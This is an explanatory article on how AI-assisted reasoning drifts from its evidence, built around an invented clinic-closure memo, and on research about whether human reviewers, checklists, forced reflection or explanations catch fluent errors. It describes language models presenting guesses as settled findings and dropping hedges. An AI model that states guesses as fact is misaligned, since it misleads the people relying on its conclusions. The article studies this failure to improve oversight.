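# Checks that can stop flawed AI-assisted reasoning before a person acts on it

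## What does it mean for AI-assisted reasoning to drift, and where can it be stopped?

People in government, medicine, law and business now work out many of their conclusions in conversation with an AI assistant. These assistants are built on large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The conclusions can read well even when little or nothing supports them. Courts, hospitals, banks, intelligence services and scientific journals have procedures, most of them older than the technology, that might catch such a conclusion before somebody acts on it.

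In an invented example, an official in a regional health authority has to recommend whether a small clinic should stay open. She gives an AI assistant two years of attendance figures, which show visits falling by a quarter. In the second exchange she asks why, and the assistant answers that patients have probably moved to the new hospital across the river. This is a guess, because the figures don't show where patients went. It sounds likely, so she doesn't question it and goes on to staff costs, the lease and the bus routes. In the sixth exchange she asks for a summary, and the assistant lists the move to the hospital among the findings. By the tenth, it is drafting a memo that recommends closure on the grounds that patients have already gone elsewhere and will lose nothing. In fact, visits fell because the clinic had fewer appointments to offer after one of its two doctors left eighteen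 months ago and the authority never replaced him.

*Drift* is the gradual movement of a line of reasoning away from its evidence or its original question, with no step that looks like an error. In this story, nobody lied, but the reasoning moved away from both. The word "probably" dropped out somewhere between the second exchange and the sixth, and the question changed from whether to close the clinic to how to close it.

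The memo is *fluent*, meaning well formed, coherent and confident in tone, and it would be fluent whether or not its claims were true. But it is not *grounded*. A grounded claim rests on evidence that exists, matches the writer's description of it, and supports the inference drawn from it. If the assistant had made up a patient survey to prove the move to the hospital, that would have been a *hallucination*, which is content that an AI system invents and presents as fact. The clinic memo contains no invented sources, so a search for them would not reveal the problem. A *check* is any step, rule, role or tool that can detect, challenge or halt a conclusion before anyone acts on it, such as a manager's second look or a court's rule on evidence.

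The clinic is made up, but researchers have produced something close to its first half. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, a study from Meta, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Google models short tasks containing an ambiguous request and a clarification, and varied the order while keeping the information the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 50.0% of the tasks when the clarification came first and at 42.8% when the ambiguous request did; for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. An ideal assistant would hold a probability p(z) for each possible reading z of the request and revise it by Bayes' rule when a clarification c arrives, p(z | c) ∝ p(c | z) p(z), so that a reading the clarification contradicts falls to about zero. Lin and colleagues instead found traces of the contradicted reading in the models' outputs, about twice as strong in computer code as in prose.

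The researchers also found a parallel to the official's sixth exchange. Of the summaries the models wrote while a request was still ambiguous, 62.5% presented the open question as settled, though only 5% contained the wrong interpretation. One of the two models also graded the answers, and the researchers do not rule out simpler explanations, such as a general sensitivity to the order of a prompt. They studied misread requests, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that a mistaken guess about why patients stay away would persist in the same way.

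### Why a guess sounds like a fact

The assistant in the example did write "probably" once, but language models often leave the word out. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports as a "consolidated finding" that they make flat assertions where the evidence calls for a hedge or for no answer.

Part of the reason lies in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, no statement in that text is labelled true or false. The model learns to write confident sentences, which read the same whether they contain a remembered fact, an inference or a guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a well-calibrated model fresh from this stage will produce errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate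 on the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Spelling follows patterns, so sorting is easy and errors are rare, but birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate for such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

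Later training reduces these errors, but the usual scoring of tests works against it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so a model maximizes its score by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

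People's preferences also seem to discourage hedging. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports earlier research that found a bias against hedged text in the human preference data developers use to refine models. It also reports an experiment with 404 participants, who agreed with a system less readily and did their task more accurately when it hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). Readers therefore lose useful information when a system leaves out the hedge.

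The model does have some internal signal that separates a guess from a fact. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. The confidence they measured in the first round predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. When they raised the internal activity associated with confidence in one model, it declined less often, and when they lowered that activity, it declined more often. But the models' stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right than the probabilities behind their answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a wider gap. On questions for which the model's stated confidence was nearly useless, simple detectors trained on its internal states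 distinguished right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. The official sees only the model's wording, which conveys this signal poorly.

### Model and user drifting together

She also contributed to the drift. She never asked how the assistant had arrived at the hospital as its answer, and each later question assumed the answer was right. A series of papers by three Rosenbackes and Martin McKee, in versions dated April 2026, is about this joint drift. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that model and user can drift together. The model presents recall, inference and guesswork equally fluently, so the user cannot tell which she is reading and relies on intuition instead. When the output happens to match her hunch, she takes the match for evidence (*false confirmation*), and a weak early assumption goes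 on to shape a lengthening chain of reasoning. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026), from the same series, calls the result "relational drift", meaning that the error spreads through the interaction and belongs to neither party alone.

This is a conceptual proposal. The internal signs of instability that the researchers hope to detect in models are "hypothesised", not validated, and they describe their suggested remedy, a monitoring layer named the Epistemic Control Loop, as a "conceptual synthesis". Their evidence for the human side is weaker than they acknowledge. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), the diagnostic paper of the series, presents three case studies as empirical support. The first shows drift. Over long conversations with the chatbot LaMDA, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine comes to treat its sentences about fear as reports of an inner life, and he ends by promising to see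 that others treat it well. The second concerns a single line from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "I want to be alive", which the press and social media repeated until people took it as fact. In the third, the researchers asked ChatGPT about a non-existent "Atlas Sheep" and received a habitat and a population of about 10,000, which is a hallucination in reply to one question. Only the first case shows a conversation drifting, and because the researchers chose it for having gone wrong, it can't show how often this happens.

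The series also overstates the machine's part in drift. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* says that language models have none of the self-regulation that makes people hesitate, but the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did hold back on doubtful questions when their instructions allowed it. The narrower claim that a conversation can sway a model has better support. Besides the Meta experiments, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models changed their stance under persuasion over several turns. The diagnosis is useful as a description of what to look for, but it is not a measurement.

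### Three levels at which a claim can fail

A colleague testing the memo might find that a source does not exist, that it exists but does not say what the memo attributes to it, or that the memo reports it correctly but the conclusion does not follow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare, makes a similar distinction by listing invented legal precedents separately from failures of basic reasoning.

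Each level takes more work to check than the one before. A clerk or a program can find out in minutes whether a patient survey exists. To check whether the survey contains a given figure, someone has to open it, find the passage and read enough around it to learn what the figure counts (all visits, say, or only those on weekdays). Judging whether falling attendance means falling demand takes someone who knows how clinics run and thinks to ask about staffing, and the answer is in a personnel file that the memo never mentions. Each check also depends on the earlier ones, since nobody can judge what a document contains without having it, or judge an inference without knowing what the evidence is. A confidential report can be hard to trace, and some inferences are obviously bad, but establishing that an inference is sound nearly always takes the most work.

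Drift tends to do its damage in the steps that take the most effort to check. The clinic's attendance figures exist and the memo reports them accurately, so a colleague who looks up every citation will find nothing wrong, and may well trust the memo more after checking. Bengio and colleagues find that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but that AI systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks. If that continues, looking up sources will catch a shrinking share of errors.

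### Where a stop is possible

Between the official's first question and the locked door of the clinic there are five points at which somebody could halt the reasoning.

| Point | What a person or tool can inspect there | What a stop takes |
|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | Each guess, in the words in which it first appeared | Doubt on the user's part, or an interruption by the software |
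| At the finished draft | The text and its citations; the conversation too, if the author kept it | An author willing to undo her own work |
| At review | The text, its citations and whatever the reviewer asks for | A reviewer whose objection counts |
| At admission into a formal decision | The document, with any record of where its claims came from | A rule under which a court, board or committee can refuse it |
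| At the moment of action | Often the decision alone | Someone, or some mechanism, able to withhold the signature, payment or order |

As the memo moves down this list, the people handling it know less about the guess but have more power to stop it. In the second exchange, the official could have stopped it by asking "How do you know?", and nobody would have had to reverse anything. The authority's board can reject the whole proposal, but no board member has opened the chat log that contains the word "probably". A record of *provenance*, meaning the sources, prompts, tools and edits behind a claim, would pass some of that early knowledge on to later readers. *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), another paper in the Rosenbacke series, proposes building such a record into the dialogue, along with set phases in which the user tries to disprove what the model has written.

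Some of the five points can disappear when the AI is an agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. Bengio and colleagues note that agents leave people fewer chances to intervene. An agent with access to the authority's email could send the landlord a notice based on the guess about the hospital, with no draft, review or board meeting first.

### What a check needs in order to work

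A procedure at any of these points can work only if it is independent and has access to the evidence, enough time, and the authority to call a halt.

*Independence* is the degree to which a check's mistakes are unrelated to those of the author and of the other checks. If the official asks the same assistant to review the memo in the same conversation, the review starts from a summary that already lists the move to the hospital as a finding. A second assistant may do little better if it runs on the same underlying model. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents with a common base model or common tools may fail together, though they note that evidence from systems in use is limited. Human colleagues are not automatically independent either. One who reads the memo before the figures will have the hospital in mind, even without *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect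 contrary evidence.

Without the evidence, a reviewer can test only whether the memo is internally consistent, and fluent text usually is. A table of appointments per doctor or a phone call to the receptionist would expose the clinic error. Either takes time, and AI assistance worsens the balance between drafting and checking because it speeds up only the drafting. A reviewer with twenty minutes for a thirty-page file will sensibly spend them checking whether the citations exist.

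A reviewer who makes the phone call and learns about the missing doctor may still only be able to comment in the margin, leaving the decision to people who want the memo finished. A *gate* is a check that stops the process until a stated condition is met. For example, the board could be required to wait to vote on closure until the clinic's manager has confirmed why attendance fell. How well a gate works depends largely on its condition. If the only condition had been that every citation lead to a real document, this memo would have passed.

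## Does a human reviewer catch a fluent error?

The usual check on a document like the clinic memo is for a second person to read it before anyone signs, and laws that require human oversight of AI rely on this check too. Suppose the official sends the memo to her manager. He can stop it only if he notices that something is wrong, and the guess about the hospital is written in the same tone as the attendance figures.

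The manager is also susceptible to automation bias, which takes two forms. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, as he would if he accepted that patients had moved to the hospital. An *error of omission* is missing something the machine did not flag, as he would if he never asked about staffing because the memo does not mention it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision-support software.

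In one experiment from that review on errors of omission, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the software missed, the readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the software. The group was small and the researchers had deliberately included many software errors in the test set, but readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there.

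People show this deference to human experts too. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Three experiments with planted wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people handle a fluent wrong answer. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost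 $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone in a university laboratory. Another 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. They could use or ignore the assistant and enter any answer. Hidden instructions, varied at random from puzzle to puzzle, made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

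Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chat's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The table gives the share of puzzles people solved in this experiment and in the third one, which added a reward and feedback for some participants.

| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
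|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The two right-hand columns include the many puzzles on which people had the assistant but never consulted it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents the first experiment's gain and loss as the results of consulting the assistant, so it probably understates the effect of asking. In the second experiment, people who had no time limit and opened the chat at least twice solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

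The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those who worked alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall measurably as they met more wrong answers. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle and found no reliable difference between puzzles the assistant got right and those it got wrong. A rating ten points higher was still associated with 22% better odds of a correct answer. But a manager who asks the official whether she is sure will learn little about whether the assistant misled her.

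The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the assistant, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It barely changed how often people followed wrong answers (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it), but people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one, partly because running out of time counted as a mistake. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where the assistant was wrong fell to 12.1%.

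In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, against 20.0% in the comparison group. This is the largest improvement in the three experiments, but these participants also did much better without the assistant, so part of the improvement came from trying harder at the puzzles. They still answered fewer puzzles correctly when the assistant was wrong (45.5%) than when they had no assistant (64.2%), though the 64.2% is based on one puzzle per person. Shaw and Nave combined the reward with the feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. The feedback would be hard to reproduce in an office, where no one tells the official within seconds that her theory about the hospital is false.

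Press accounts give two rates at which people followed the assistant's wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw's figure of about 80%, which comes from the first experiment (79.8%). Orland (2026), in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, an article for Ars Technica, gives 73.2%, which pools all three experiments, including participants with a time limit and those with rewards. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7% of trials, and rejected it but still failed on 7.1%. Both rates cover only trials on which the assistant was wrong and the participant opened the chat. Orland presents his figure as a result across all 1,372 participants and over 9,500 trials, which makes it sound much broader. In the first experiment,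 participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which the assistant was set to give a wrong answer, and followed that answer 79.8% of the time, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

These rates also overstate the assistant's influence. When the assistant was wrong, it always gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own, so some participants would have given that answer anyway and received only false confirmation. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer without scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, which can't distinguish someone who weighed the explanation and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the assistant's influence, because the study randomized who had the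 assistant and when it was wrong.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Puzzles are very different from professional work, and most of the participants had no special skill at them. Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate for experts comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

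| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so each drop combines the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Even so, very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

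The researchers, not an AI system, supplied the suggestions in this experiment, though the radiologists believed that a newly developed product had made them. This let the researchers choose which suggestions would be wrong and include enough of them to measure their effect. The study can therefore show that wrong advice draws radiologists away from the right rating and that experience weakens the effect, but not how often this happens in a hospital. Twelve errors in 40 is far more than a product in clinical use would make, no patient's care depended on the readings, and a real system might fail on different images. These differences could push the result in opposite directions, since radiologists might look harder when a patient is waiting but less hard when their software is nearly always right.

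Training in AI use did not prevent the effect in one randomised trial that Sánchez describes. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. For one group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the language-model advice on three of the six written cases. The other group received unaltered advice. All the physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

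A doctor can also arrive at an AI assistant's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happened. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant ran in all of them but showed its suggestions only in some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see it and in 38.8% if not. The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19), and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The 38.8% still shows how often doctors can appear to follow the assistant without being influenced by it. Overall, the doctors were more accurate when they could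 see its suggestions. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of those consultations and 62.3% of the others.

Doctors reject good advice as well. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on complex written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who could reliably tell its good advice from its bad would have scored at least as well as the model. The trial did not measure why the physicians fell short. They may have questioned the model poorly or held on to a first impression, but these are guesses.

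### Errors that no machine suggested

Reviewers can also miss a mistake when, unlike in the cases above, no advice pulls them toward it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted, whereas GPT-4 could find certain flaws. The rate would depend heavily on how hard the flaw was to see, so it does not carry over to other kinds of error. The result does show that expert readers do not reliably catch planted flaws, and automation bias is not needed to explain why.

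Workload may be part of the explanation. At ICML, one of the largest conferences in the field, submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Some reviewers have responded by using AI. In a survey by Kim and colleagues after the 2026 conference, 22.5% of the reviewers whom the organisers had forbidden to use language models said they had used one. Many more may have done so, since reviewers had to admit breaking the rules to be counted. An editor who relies on human review to check AI-assisted writing may therefore receive a review that is also AI-assisted and less independent than expected.

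### A trial in which doctors with an AI made fewer errors

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) report a much better outcome in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each of 107 consecutive patients at a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease, using the patients' records. One of the two, chosen at random, had help from AMIE, an experimental Google system built on a language model, which supplied a complete written assessment and answered questions in a chat window. Subspecialists judged both versions without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments written with AMIE and 24.3% of those written without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments written with AMIE and 37.4% of the others.

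The cardiologists reported that AMIE produced a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. In one case, it described excess muscular strands in the heart's main chamber that the imaging report did not mention. It withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about them. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "most often identified" when a cardiologist oversees the system.

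Their data do not establish this, because the count comes from the cardiologists' own reports and leaves out every hallucination they failed to notice. If AMIE hallucinates in a share *e* of cases and the cardiologists miss a share *m* of those, they will report hallucinations in a share *e*(1 − *m*) of cases. A figure of 6.5% is equally consistent with cardiologists who caught every hallucination (*e* = 6.5%, *m* = 0) and cardiologists who missed half (*e* = 13%, *m* = 0.5). Some missed hallucinations could be among the errors that the subspecialists found in 13.1% of assisted assessments. The subspecialists' comments on those assessments mention diagnostic overreach and occasional leaps in logic, but O'Sullivan and colleagues do not separate AMIE's mistakes from the cardiologists' own.

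The blinded comparison is sounder evidence, but for a different claim, that doctors with AMIE make fewer errors in total. People can make fewer errors in total with an assistant and still catch few of the assistant's errors. Suppose an assistant is right in a share *p* of cases, and its users are right with probability *r* when the assistant is right and *w* when the assistant is wrong. The users' average accuracy is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *r* was 71.0% and *w* was 31.5%, so the assistant would raise accuracy above the unaided 45.8% if it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time and people treated it the same way, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles but still follow four in five of the wrong answers they asked for.

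The total matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt AMIE, although the trial used past records and its judges came from the centre where developers had refined the system. Anyone relying on the cardiologist to stop AMIE's errors needs to know *m*, which nobody measured.

### What separates these cases

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest why some reviewers do better. Expertise helps, though less than one might hope. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at four levels of experience to diagnose rare blood diseases, first unaided and then with ten suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the less experienced physicians more accurate but did not significantly help specialists. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed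 to improve or did worse than before. The people who gain most from an assistant are therefore often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Experts may also lose skill as they use the tool. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

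Both groups of cardiologists had another advantage over AMIE because they could open the patient's scans and test results as well as the written reports, while AMIE had only the reports. In one case, AMIE found two different measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping and concluded that one must be an error. The cardiologist saw in the chart that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests. AMIE's sources were real and it reported them correctly, but its inference was wrong because it did not have the dates. The inference in the clinic memo also failed because a fact was missing from the text. The official's manager could catch the official's error in the same way by checking the personnel file, if it were available.

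Reviewers need more than access to the evidence. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, and the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that the effort of checking matters more. In colonoscopy, detection software marks a spot on the screen and the doctor only has to look at it. In one randomised trial, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. A language model's diagnosis is harder to verify, because testing it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Shaw and Nave's results count against a simple version of this hypothesis. Anyone can test the answer of ten cents with one addition, yet participants accepted most of the wrong answers they saw to puzzles of this kind. Reviewers also have to think of making an easy check, and redesigned review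 steps are meant to prompt them to do so.

Error rates also differ widely between the studies. Between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong in the puzzle experiments, the mammography study and the trial of AI-trained physicians, while the cardiologists reported significant hallucinations in only 6.5% of cases. Rare errors do less damage in total, but each one may be harder to catch, because a reader who has found nothing wrong in the last forty documents has little reason to search the next. None of these studies tested this by varying the error rate. The planted-error experiments exaggerate how often a good system makes mistakes, but they could also overstate how well people would spot those mistakes when they are rare.

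A person who sees one case at a time may not learn how often a system fails. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. As Sánchez points out, clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge from them how the model performs across a population. The official's manager has the same difficulty with memos, and unlike a doctor whose patient falls ill, he may never find out that one of them was wrong.

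## Which changes to the review step make people check?

If an organisation cannot rely on its reviewers to notice a fluent error, it can change what they must do before approving a document. It can ask for their own answer first or for a written reason for each decision. It can also add explanations, confidence ratings or a checklist. Researchers have tested most of these changes by planting wrong advice and counting how many people accept it. Some changes help, but others that sound just as sensible have no effect or make people more likely to accept an error.

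### Answering before the advice arrives

*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), shortly before chatbots came into wide use. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it chose the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals.

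Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button if they wanted it. People who answer first or have to wait can form their own view and compare it with the machine's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to read the explanation. The researchers expected people who clicked the button to engage with the explanation because they had asked for it.

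| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did much better. The three designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

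Total accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice. Calculating from the averages gives a rate of correct choices, on meals where the AI was right, of about 72% when people saw its advice at once and about 67% with forcing. Suppose a share *q* of the advice is wrong, and forcing gains *g* points of accuracy on the wrong advice and loses *l* points on the rest. Forcing then raises total accuracy only if *qg* > (1 − *q*)*l*. With a gain of 19 points and a loss of 5, *q* has to exceed about 21%. This figure is rough, because it rests on rounded averages and the 5-point loss could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing could lower total accuracy when an assistant is wrong only one time in ten. Forcing may still be worth using where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. In the clinic example, a needless phone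 call takes the manager ten minutes, whereas reopening a closed clinic could take years.

Forcing does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people with a low "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). Buçinca and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. When the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient removed and the best replacement chosen) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier task of choosing which ingredient to remove.

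Making people wait also doesn't determine what they do with the time. Stanford Law School's *Cognitive Escrow*, an opinion piece without data, proposes that software use the time between a prompt and its reply to make users reconsider their assumptions. It also points out that professionals skip optional checks when they are tired or short of time, which is a good argument for building checks into the process.

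### Writing down a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, with a language model, that required people to justify each decision in writing. Students in a data science course at a US university drafted a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The researchers had designed each of the others to contain a different flaw: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, or a structure unsuited to a proposal.

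In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half, chosen at random, also had to write a brief reason each time. Students who gave no reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 81% without reasons and 86% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In these results, requiring reasons reduced errors without making students reject good advice, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest drop in acceptance of sound suggestions.

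The main drawback was the extra time. Leaving aside students who accepted all eight suggestions, the median student spent 297 seconds on the decisions with the requirement and 121 without it, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. The experiment can't show whether the writing itself helped or only the extra time, and many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" and "worth adding", or repeated the benefits listed by the AI. Some who rejected flawed suggestions gave the same reason every time ("Not really necessary"), so they may have been right without noticing the flaw. Students did best on the illogical reading of results, which they could detect from the text, and most of those who rejected it identified the mistake. The clinic memo's weakness is also a bad inference, but the memo leaves out the fact that would expose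 it.

Asking reviewers a specific question about the AI's work has had less clear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors, and according to the abstract, that prompt reduced overreliance. However, the group's advantage was statistically significant only over the "what if" group, not over people with no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for participants' traits, the odds of an accurate review were lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt.

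Other wording may work better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which users got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. "What is this plan assuming?" seems like the right question for the clinic memo, but it has weaker evidence behind it than asking people to defend each decision.

### When explanations help

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers, some of them wrong. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations, which developers often add to AI advice in the hope of making bad reasoning easy to see, made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered reliance on wrong answers and raised it on right ones, though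 by less than explanations did.

One likely reason is that people take an explanation's presence as a sign of competence and don't check its content. They did notice when the content was visibly bad, though. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation. But the contradictions arose naturally rather than by random assignment, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Explanations and sources also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, such as the "How do you know?" that could have stopped the clinic error early.

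*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) accounts for the mixed results by proposing that people weigh effort against benefit, and use an explanation when it saves them effort compared with doing the task themselves. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the researchers made the task harder, and overreliance rose when they made the explanations harder to understand. A bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which fits the effect of rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants as finding that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

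By this standard, a paragraph on why patients prefer modern hospitals would not help the official's manager, because he would still have to find out where the patients went. He could use a sentence saying that the assistant had no data on where they went and inferred the move from the fall in visits, because he could confirm that by opening one spreadsheet.

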